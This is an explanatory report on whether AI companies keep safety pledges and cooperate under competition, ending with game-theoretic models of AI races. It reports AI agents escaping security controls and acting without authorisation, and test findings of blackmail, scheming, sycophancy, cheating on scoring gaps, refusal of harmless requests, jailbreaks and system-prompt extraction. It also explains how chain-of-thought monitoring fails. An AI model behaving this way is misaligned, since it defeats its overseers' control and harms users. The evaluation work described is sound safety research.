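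OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the July incident and evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. That evidence makes August 2026 the best available test of the company's promise to halt at that level. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra workloads but let some training and evaluation continue where they met new security requirements. It could argue that this kept the promise, since it had found only that Astra might be Critical and was specifying the safeguards the framework called for.

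In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the revision was still in progress on 18 August. The framework led to a prompt public warning and real restrictions, but not a complete halt, and OpenAI was writing the conditions for resuming work while it waited to resume.

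The company paused training of its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got round its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra model it had just begun to release. OpenAI had planned to launch it to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Withholding a model scheduled for launch is probably a greater sacrifice than delaying a training run, because customers may immediately buy from a rival, although OpenAI could still sell the original Astra.

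### How companies scored on the 2023 and 2024 pledges

Researchers have also tried to measure compliance across the industry. The White House pledges of July 2023, which sixteen companies eventually signed, contained eight commitments. Companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

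In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies' disclosures against a detailed guide they had built from these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

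The method measures public evidence, not what companies actually do. A company would score zero if it guarded its weights well but revealed nothing, and it could score well by publishing an impressive policy that it ignored. The low marks for security therefore show that outsiders can have no way to check whether a company has kept a public promise, even on the commitment that matters most if a dangerous model exists. They do not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected.

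The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen companies appear on METR's list of frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. By this count, these ten kept the promise, and they include all the largest American developers. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They were still missing at least seven months after the deadline, since the list includes a Google framework from September 2025.

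Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most of the frameworks specified neither a numerical risk tolerance nor the level of capability at which the company would pause. The scoring predates Anthropic's and Google's 2026 revisions, so it does not reflect Google's additional thresholds or Anthropic's removal of its pledge.

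The signatories in Seoul also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets Anthropic continue in a close race with careless rivals. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds and take its circumstances into account. If so, the strongest promise made in Seoul commits a company to very little.

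### What the White House Accord adds

The September 2026 accord sets out specific steps rather than broad principles. By 31 December, the six signatories are to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a process for checking, among other things, that their models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA. That check addresses the kind of failure that led to OpenAI's July and September pauses.

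The signatories have committed to a deadline of 31 January 2027 for the minimum internal standards, but the White House says only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Missing the review date would be embarrassing but would not clearly break a promise.

Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will be harder to see whether an auditor can examine an unreleased model or question the people who decided to train it. A developer could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to check that certain documents exist. The earlier pledges suggest this is a real risk, since companies were much better at publishing policies than at giving evidence of their security. No deadline had passed by early December 2026, so the accord had no record of compliance.

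### What embedded evaluators could see

Anthropic's policy already provides for some outside review. Reviewers receive a Risk Report with few or no redactions and have 30 days to comment on it publicly. They must have relevant expertise and no close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company.

Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. It also promises outside reviews about once a year, which check whether it followed its own procedures but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

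A reviewer who reads a company's report depends on what the company chose to include. An embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, could look for what the report left out. In August, for example, an evaluator at OpenAI could have checked which Astra workloads were still running and whether each met the new security standard. An evaluator at Anthropic could find out whether anyone had used a new model to work on its successor before the 14 days ended.

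Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators in September, but their public statements do not show whether any had started work by early December or how much they would be allowed to see. Amodei wants the law to require this access because he thinks the public would otherwise struggle to trust what AI companies say about safety.

The terms on which evaluators work will matter as much as their presence. If a company can remove evaluators, choose which systems they see or stop them from publishing, their presence may only make the company look more trustworthy. Anthropic's rules for report reviewers are a reasonable starting point, because reviewers can criticise the company openly as long as they protect confidential information. If Anthropic also applied its conflict-of-interest rules to embedded evaluators, that could help settle Sacks's charge that METR is too close to the company's investors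 and staff.

### Why the companies held back

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped some work immediately after the July attack, and the September pause followed another escape. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had published its promise to halt at the Critical level, but it discovered weaknesses in its monitoring and isolation only after its agents had escaped.

The companies' written rules had some influence on what they did. Anthropic's policy led it to strengthen safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI's definition of Critical gave it a reason to restrict Astra and warn the public. A written threshold also lets employees and outsiders ask why a company has not acted. But several rules changed just before they would have become demanding. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before applying it, and removed its pledge to pause in the same month that it found it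 increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a key threshold.

Some revisions made the commitments stronger. In April 2026, Google strengthened the security it recommends for several kinds of dangerous model, and Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Companies seem more willing to add procedures and protections than to keep a rule that could stop them altogether.

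Commercial convenience is harder to rule out. OpenAI gave up computing power and time, but after a public accident a company also has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. Anthropic's delay came when it had new models on sale and fresh capital. Large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had also made safety legislation more likely, and Amodei published his proposals for it on the day of the delay. A company is more persuasive in asking Congress to slow everyone if it has just slowed itself down. The delay may still have been sincere, but Anthropic probably gave up less by delaying in November than it would have at most other times.

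The two companies were also slowing at about the same time. If each loses six weeks, neither falls behind the other, although Google, Meta and developers abroad may gain on both. The pauses of 2026 are therefore little evidence of whether either company would pause alone while its closest competitor took its customers. They do show that frontier developers can stop important work for weeks without collapsing, which weakens any claim that competition makes all restraint impossible.

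### The case that would settle it

Before January, Anthropic could publish the conditions its safeguards must meet for pretraining to resume, which would be a partial test of whether its safety commitments hold. If it missed those conditions and extended the delay, an embedded evaluator could confirm that safety had determined the date. The evaluator could also report if Anthropic instead changed the conditions and started on time.

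A safety commitment would face a decisive test if a developer finished a model that crossed a threshold in its own framework while a close rival was about to release a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and no recent accident was forcing the developer to be careful. The commitment would hold if the developer kept the model off the market, and lost customers, until an outside evaluator confirmed that the model met the standard as it stood before testing began.

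## Whether joint safety research holds under competition

Joint safety research rarely reduces a developer's sales, and its main drawback for the developer is what rivals learn from it. Competition therefore leaves more room for joint research that reveals less to rivals.

| Form | Who takes part | What they share | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Little, because sharing is voluntary |
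| AI Safety Fund | Developers and charities pay, outside researchers do the work | Money | Grant terms, which bind the researchers |
| Jointly signed papers | Researchers from several companies | Arguments and published results | The authors' reputations |
| Cross-evaluation, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to public models, and test results | Goodwill, since each controlled access to its own models |
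| Second cross-evaluation, discussed in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to models already on sale | A contract, if they signed one |

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to determine what information rivals could share. All the members then signed the agreement.

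The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. Members can report flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its safety training) or a way to corrupt its training data. They can share what they know about people trying to attack their models. They can also warn each other about dangerous capabilities, for example in hacking or biological weapons.

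If Google reports a prompt that breaks Gemini's safety training, it can expect similar reports in return, since the same prompt may work on Claude and ChatGPT. A warning that an unfinished model can plan a cyberattack unaided would reveal much more to rivals.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have successfully shared the information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. Sharing these doesn't require a company to reveal what its next model can do. No rule stops a member from withholding an awkward discovery, and outsiders have only the Forum's own account of how well the exchange works.

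More than a year after its members signed their agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still asking for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that might help. Asianet Newsable reports that the exemption is now part of an annual defence bill.

The Frontier Model Forum has also done some of the groundwork for commitments. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a May 2025 document on when a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. It presents the threshold as an emerging industry consensus. Each company still decides what to put in its own safety framework.

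### Pooled money and joint signatures

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, announced the Forum's AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million in initial funding. The fund pays independent researchers, especially for work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and no company has to act on what the researchers find.

Ten million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size, less than a thousandth of the $14 billion that Townhall expected OpenAI alone to lose in 2026. A developer could keep paying its share under almost any competitive pressure, so the fund's survival is weak evidence of how much its backers would sacrifice for joint research.

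Signing a joint paper requires even less of a company. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published one on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. A person or another model can read that text for signs that the model plans to cheat. According to OpenAI (2025), the paper suggests that this method is fragile but effective.

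Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is fragile because training can make that reasoning misleading. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. The paper asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect their ability to monitor a model this way. If a new method made models cheaper to run but their reasoning unreadable, a developer that followed this advice and refused to use the method might fall behind one that used it. The signatures on the paper do not oblige any company to refuse.

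Researchers from different developers also work together on experiments. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and that even models from the same company disagreed. Research like this needs little cooperation from the companies whose models it tests, since those models are commercially available.

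### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The cross-evaluation of summer 2025 required more trust. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the external safety filters on its own models, because they would have blocked the more dangerous test questions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, helped arrange the exercise.

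Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July, and the companies published their reports together on 27 August. Both companies have since replaced the tested models several times, so the scores are out of date.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used its own model, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests, to test each model. Given 250 starting instructions, it invented situations and played the part of a user in conversations of 32 or 80 turns. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, in nearly all cases without being told which model was being tested.

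When their standing instructions encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making bombs and buying stolen identities, often after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but usually needed more persuasion, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. However, o3 also refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

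Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In some long conversations, models began by questioning a simulated user's apparent delusions and ended by encouraging them. Anthropic also put the models in fictional situations that gave them a reason to blackmail someone. o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent, but Anthropic had to modify the situations for these two models, so it could not compare their rates directly with those of the others.

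### What OpenAI found in Claude

Of the four subjects in OpenAI's report, Claude did best on following the instructions of the business running the service when a user tries to override them. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000.

OpenAI tested for jailbreaks by disguising 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways each, for about 1,200 attempts on each model. Claude was weakest against a very simple disguise, putting the question in the past tense. When asked what the most effective tactics for promoting racism had been "in the past", both Claude models gave an organised list. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the failures and concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap.

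Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions. OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If that ratio were one to one, a model that refused 70 of 100 questions would give 15 wrong answers, and a model that answered them all would give 50. A rival with different priorities is well placed to ask whether the first model is safer or just less useful, which depends on what people want it for.

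The last subject was scheming, which includes lying about a task and deliberately underperforming. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 situations in which a model could gain by deceiving someone, and OpenAI ran each 100 times. It found almost no difference overall between the two companies' models. OpenAI acknowledges that averages can mislead here. A model that schemed every time in one situation and never in the other twelve would average only 7.7 per cent.

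### What the two companies could not see

Both reports warn against ranking the models by these results. Anthropic had built its main testing software for Claude, and the software made OpenAI's models use tools through plain text instead of the system OpenAI designed for them. As a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations. OpenAI had developed many of its hardest prompts by attacking its own models and replayed them against Claude, so it could easily have missed weaknesses that only Claude had.

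Competition probably caused a more serious gap. Anthropic could not run any test that relied on a model's private reasoning, because OpenAI hides that text from users of its API. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the text. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and found that Opus 4 often avoided the language of deception even as it deceived, while o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie. Anthropic could not make a similar discovery about o3. Weeks earlier, researchers at both companies had put their names to a paper on why such reasoning is worth reading.

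The reports still show good faith. Anthropic published its finding that o3 was as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, and OpenAI published tests on which Claude beat o3. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to object, but both reports contain many findings that the company being evaluated would have preferred to keep private.

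### Whether the findings changed a release

All six models were already on sale, so no finding from the exercise could have stopped a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before the reports came out, and Anthropic had not tested it.

OpenAI says that GPT-5 did much better on misuse and sycophancy, two of the problems Anthropic found. But it credits its own training methods and writes that Anthropic's findings generally matched research it was already doing. Bowman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic tested after the exercise, had improved on misuse and, to a lesser degree, sycophancy. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's standing instructions in ways it expected to reduce sycophancy. Neither report comes closer than this to linking the exercise with a change in a product. Sycophancy was not among the four subjects OpenAI tested, so the evidence behind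 the new instructions probably came from Anthropic's own tests.

The clearest effect was on the tests. Anthropic says working on unfamiliar models helped it improve its tools, and OpenAI says the exercise led it to re-examine some of its evaluations. Better tests may well have influenced later releases, but outsiders cannot trace that influence.

The pauses in work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed incidents rather than joint research between rivals. OpenAI's pauses followed misconduct by its own agents. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, Nolan (2026) reported in September. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Outside testing can therefore contribute to a costly pause, but in this case the tester was not a competitor and the incident was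 too serious to ignore.

### The attempt at a second round

Dataconomy reported in 2025 that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped to test future models, cover more subjects and persuade other developers to do the same. Neither company appears to have published a second round by early December 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed stress-testing each other's AI models, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September 2026. The companies and their lawyers had talked earlier that year about a legally binding agreement, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

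Accounts of what happened next conflict. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* says it is unclear whether the companies completed the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal, relying on a podcast that gave no reason for the decision. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from one unnamed person, and neither company commented.

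Ehsan suggests that legal liability may explain the collapse. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a fault, OpenAI released the model anyway and someone was harmed, the warning would be strong evidence in court. Musk, who proposed a similar scheme in September, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". That liability would make a rival's warning hard to ignore and give a company's lawyers a reason not to invite one.

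The fear of liability is reasonable. California sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But liability cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI has invited in several independent testers, whose warnings would be just as damaging in court.

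### Access and the fear of copying

A rival's test also produces material that could help the rival compete. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* claims that distillation can give a smaller model 80 to 90 per cent of a frontier model's performance with much less computing power.

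Anthropic's main test in 2025 combined about 1,000 conversations, each with 16 responses from the model under test, and 250 longer ones, which would have had about 40 responses each. If those figures are for each model, Anthropic collected about 26,000 responses from every OpenAI model it tested. That is probably too few to copy a model's abilities but enough to imitate some of its habits. A promise not to keep the data addresses this risk, though OpenAI would have had trouble checking that Anthropic complied.

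The companies were already in dispute over access when they published their reports. At the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. SQ Magazine attributes this to violations of Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tool while they prepared GPT-5. It said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry.

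The joint reports came out less than four weeks later. This is the best evidence that safety cooperation can survive a commercial dispute, although Anthropic had finished its tests before the dispute became public and both companies only had to publish their results.

The exception for safety testing was valuable, but Anthropic defined it and could withdraw it. Safety testing is also hard to separate from competitive research. If OpenAI asks Claude to find and exploit a flaw in a program, the answer gives OpenAI's safety team information it needs about how dangerous Claude is as a hacker. It also shows how good Claude is at programming, which OpenAI's product team would like to know.

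In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI reversed the decision in December after the two companies agreed on stronger contractual protections for the use of its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. So even companies whose leaders have fought each other in court can agree on rules against copying. But both companies stood to gain customers from this deal, whereas a testing agreement brings in no revenue.

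Copying has also given rivals a reason to cooperate. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods of detecting Chinese companies that distil their models through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*. None of the three loses customers to the others by sharing these methods, and all of them gain if a cheaper competitor finds copying harder. The work has some value for safety, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It also protects the three companies' revenue, which makes it one of the easier kinds of cooperation to sustain.

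### What companies keep to themselves

Much safety research never reaches rival companies. Bowman and colleagues write that a significant fraction of the work on testing models for misaligned behaviour takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. They give this as one reason for the cross-evaluation, because developers that cannot see each other's work may share the same blind spots. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month delay before publishing some papers on generative AI.

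Companies sometimes have a good reason to keep safety results secret. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three groups: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. The exact prompts and answers from a test could help an attacker, so a company might tell the public only that its model can help with a dangerous experiment. But a company that decides which of its own results to keep private can also hide embarrassing ones.

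Counting published papers would be a poor way to measure how much research is joint. The cross-evaluation would count as two separate reports, each from a single company, even though each company gave the other access to its models. The paper on chains of thought would count as joint work by several developers, although none of them had to give a rival access to its systems to sign it. A better measure would record whether each company gave its rivals access or information they could not otherwise have obtained.

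### Developers who stay out

Meserole's list of Forum members includes Meta but not SpaceX, Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere or the Chinese developers. The Forum lets a company learn from its rivals' warnings without submitting a model to anyone. The planners of SAFA, the three companies' proposed standards body, do not expect it to assess Meta's models at first.

Membership of the Forum is little guide to how a company's models behave. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measured how often they cheat on tasks by exploiting gaps in the scoring. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 50.9 per cent for SpaceX's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, made by Google, a founding member of the Forum. Nvidia, which is outside the Forum, has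 developed 12 new safety tests with Gray Swan.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls its conclusions. It can compare rivals every few months without needing them to trust each other, but as an outsider it cannot see a model's training or the work a company does before release.

### Which forms have lasted

The forms of cooperation that require the least from the companies have lasted best. The information-sharing agreement has been in place since March 2025 and now also covers detecting copying. Jointly signed papers require no continuing relationship. The cross-evaluation exposed the companies more, and it has had one published round.

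Effort, as well as rivalry, may limit how often AI companies test each other's models. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and work best with people who know the other company's models. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers, and Anthropic has released several. OpenAI found the joint exercise fairly straightforward but wanted common testing software before trying another. It also said government institutes could do this work especially well.

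In 2025, Anthropic's researchers could test OpenAI's models only through an API and could not read o3's reasoning. The most revealing access has since gone to testers that do not compete with the company they test. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro, they can see saved versions of models in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine some unreleased models, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

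The public may benefit from this exchange, because a neutral tester has no product to improve with what it learns and can examine a model early enough to affect its launch. But it gives up the experience of a rival developer that has spent years finding faults in similar models. Bowman and colleagues also point out that there are too many ways to design these tests for any single team to explore them all. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Cross-testing would be most useful as a supplement to embedded assessment, with rivals contributing tests and a neutral organisation running them on unreleased models.

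### A finding that costs a launch

The 2026 talks would not have produced a decisive test of whether joint safety research holds under competition, because the reported terms excluded unreleased models. In a better test, OpenAI would give Anthropic, or a tester using Anthropic's methods, a finished model a month before its launch. If the evaluation showed that the model could escape its security controls, OpenAI would have to choose between delaying the launch and selling a model that its rival knew to be unsafe, perhaps in the same week that Google released a competing model.

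If OpenAI delayed the release, published the finding and gave Anthropic its next model on the same terms, joint research would have changed an expensive decision and continued afterward. If OpenAI fixed the fault but never invited Anthropic back, the research would have worked once before competition ended it.

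## Whether rivals have reason to keep a safety agreement

A company that holds back for safety gives up profit now in return for a rival's restraint later, so it has to expect their competition to continue. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei would also prefer that, but he said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers several answers, which rest on different assumptions about who would suffer from a disaster and how soon a company would learn that its rival had cheated.

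### A worked example

Suppose two developers agree to hold back. Each quarter, a developer earns:

- T = 5 if it races while its rival holds back;
- R = 3 if both hold back;
- P = 1 if both race;
- 0 if it holds back while its rival races.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. If the game lasted a single quarter, each developer would race, because it would earn more by racing whatever the other did (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Each would then earn 1, when both would have earned 3 if neither had raced. This situation is known as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real AI races have this structure, arguing that the prize may be smaller than it looks and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

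Repetition gives the developers a reason to hold back. Suppose each keeps the agreement until it discovers a breach, and then races for good. Let d be the weight a developer puts on next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's. Keeping the agreement is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

If a breach pays for L quarters before the rival responds, the cheat earns T in each of those quarters and P in every quarter afterwards. That is worth

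[T(1 − dᴸ) + P dᴸ] / (1 − d).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when R ≥ T − dᴸ(T − P), which rearranges to

dᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a company gains each quarter by cheating before its rival responds. The bottom is what the company then loses because of that response. Here the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5.

The weight d depends on patience and on how long the race is likely to last. If a developer values a unit of profit next quarter at 0.95 of a unit today, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending for good each quarter, then d = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The agreement survives a four-quarter lag, because 0.855⁴ (about 0.534) is above the threshold of about 0.5, but fails at five quarters, because 0.855⁵ (about 0.457) is below it. Keeping the agreement is worth 20.7 in total, while cheating is worth 19.7 with a four-quarter lag and 21.9 with a five-quarter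 one.

| Change to the example | dᴸ must be at least | Longest lag the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4 quarters |
| The chance that the race ends rises to 25 per cent a quarter (d = 0.7125) | 0.50 | 2 quarters |
| Racing alone pays 10 instead of 5 | 0.78 | 1 quarter |
| A third firm outside the agreement cuts R from 3 to 2 | 0.75 | 1 quarter |

Inspection works by shortening the lag. If an embedded evaluator exposed every breach within a quarter, the original agreement would hold even if the race had a 47 per cent chance of ending each quarter. A less reliable evaluator could also be enough. If it has a chance q of catching a breach in any quarter, the average value of dᴸ is qd / (1 − (1 − q)d), which reaches 0.5 when q is about 17 per cent. False alarms would do more damage than missed breaches. If the evaluator wrongly reported a breach in one quarter out of twenty,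 the agreement would be worth 17.5 instead of 20.7, because a single mistake would start a permanent race.

A company is more tempted to break a safety agreement when it could gain more by racing while its rivals comply. That gain could grow if AI became good enough at building better AI that a short lead turned into a permanent one. If breaking the agreement could decide the race, the rivals' threat to race later would not deter a company from doing it.

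The third firm takes customers from the two that hold back, which lowers R. The table assumes that a developer that races can defend itself against the third firm, so T and P stay the same. If R fell to 1, joint restraint would leave the two no better off than joint racing, and no amount of inspection could sustain the agreement.

The example probably overstates how long a delay in detecting cheating real companies could tolerate. In it, a cheat gains the same 5 units every quarter, but a lead in AI may grow over time. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a year of undetected racing could put one of them much further ahead than usual.

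### When a disaster would ruin both companies

The example also leaves out the reason for the agreement, which is that racing could end in catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this risk. In its model, two companies each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the more advanced company goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

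A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both companies race instead of pacing, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. A company's own extra speed is worth (1 − g)α to it, if its rival's speed stays the same. What the companies do depends on how the risk of disaster compares with these two figures:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing, because growth is worth more to them than safety.
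- If it lies between the two figures, they may both pace or both race, and either outcome can sustain itself.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself but all-out racing cannot.

Risk here means the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the model's changing risk does.

In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. If the companies start level and pace together, each earns 0.4 for every unit of its initial profit rate, compared with about 0.345 if they race. But a leader that slows down alone, against a rival that always races, earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Both companies would prefer to pace, but they can end up racing because each loses about 1.5 per cent by slowing down first.

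When the risk is in the middle range, a threat to race forever after a breach can keep both companies pacing, but it works less well if a company can hide its progress. A company that races undetected for a time L gains a lasting lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the pacing speed as a fraction of top speed. When g is 0.5, a hidden year is worth half a year of progress at top speed. If the detection lag is long enough, a company gains more by cheating than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release. This would help only in the middle range, because at lower risk the companies would race even if they could see all of each other's progress, and at higher risk pacing can hold however long the lag.

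The result depends on the companies knowing the risk and expecting a disaster to destroy their own business. They don't consider harm to everyone else, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they did. The danger depends only on the most advanced company. If that remained true with three companies, an outsider well behind the other two would add no danger, but one that overtook them would set the level of danger for everybody.

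*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for countries, arguing that self-interest could lead them to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two players each decide once whether to stop. The model can therefore show why a country might sign, but not whether that country would keep the agreement after seeing what the other did.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes things worse

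Inspection reveals what a company is doing and may also reveal how capable its models are. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why revealing capability could be dangerous. In the paper's model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race to build the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. Each team also has a level of enmity, which is how much it minds losing to a rival. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

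When two teams are at full enmity and know each other's capability, the weaker one has nothing to lose, so it gives up all its safety. The stronger one can keep only as much safety as its lead without falling behind. If it leads by 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, but if it leads by 0.05, the chance is 95 per cent.

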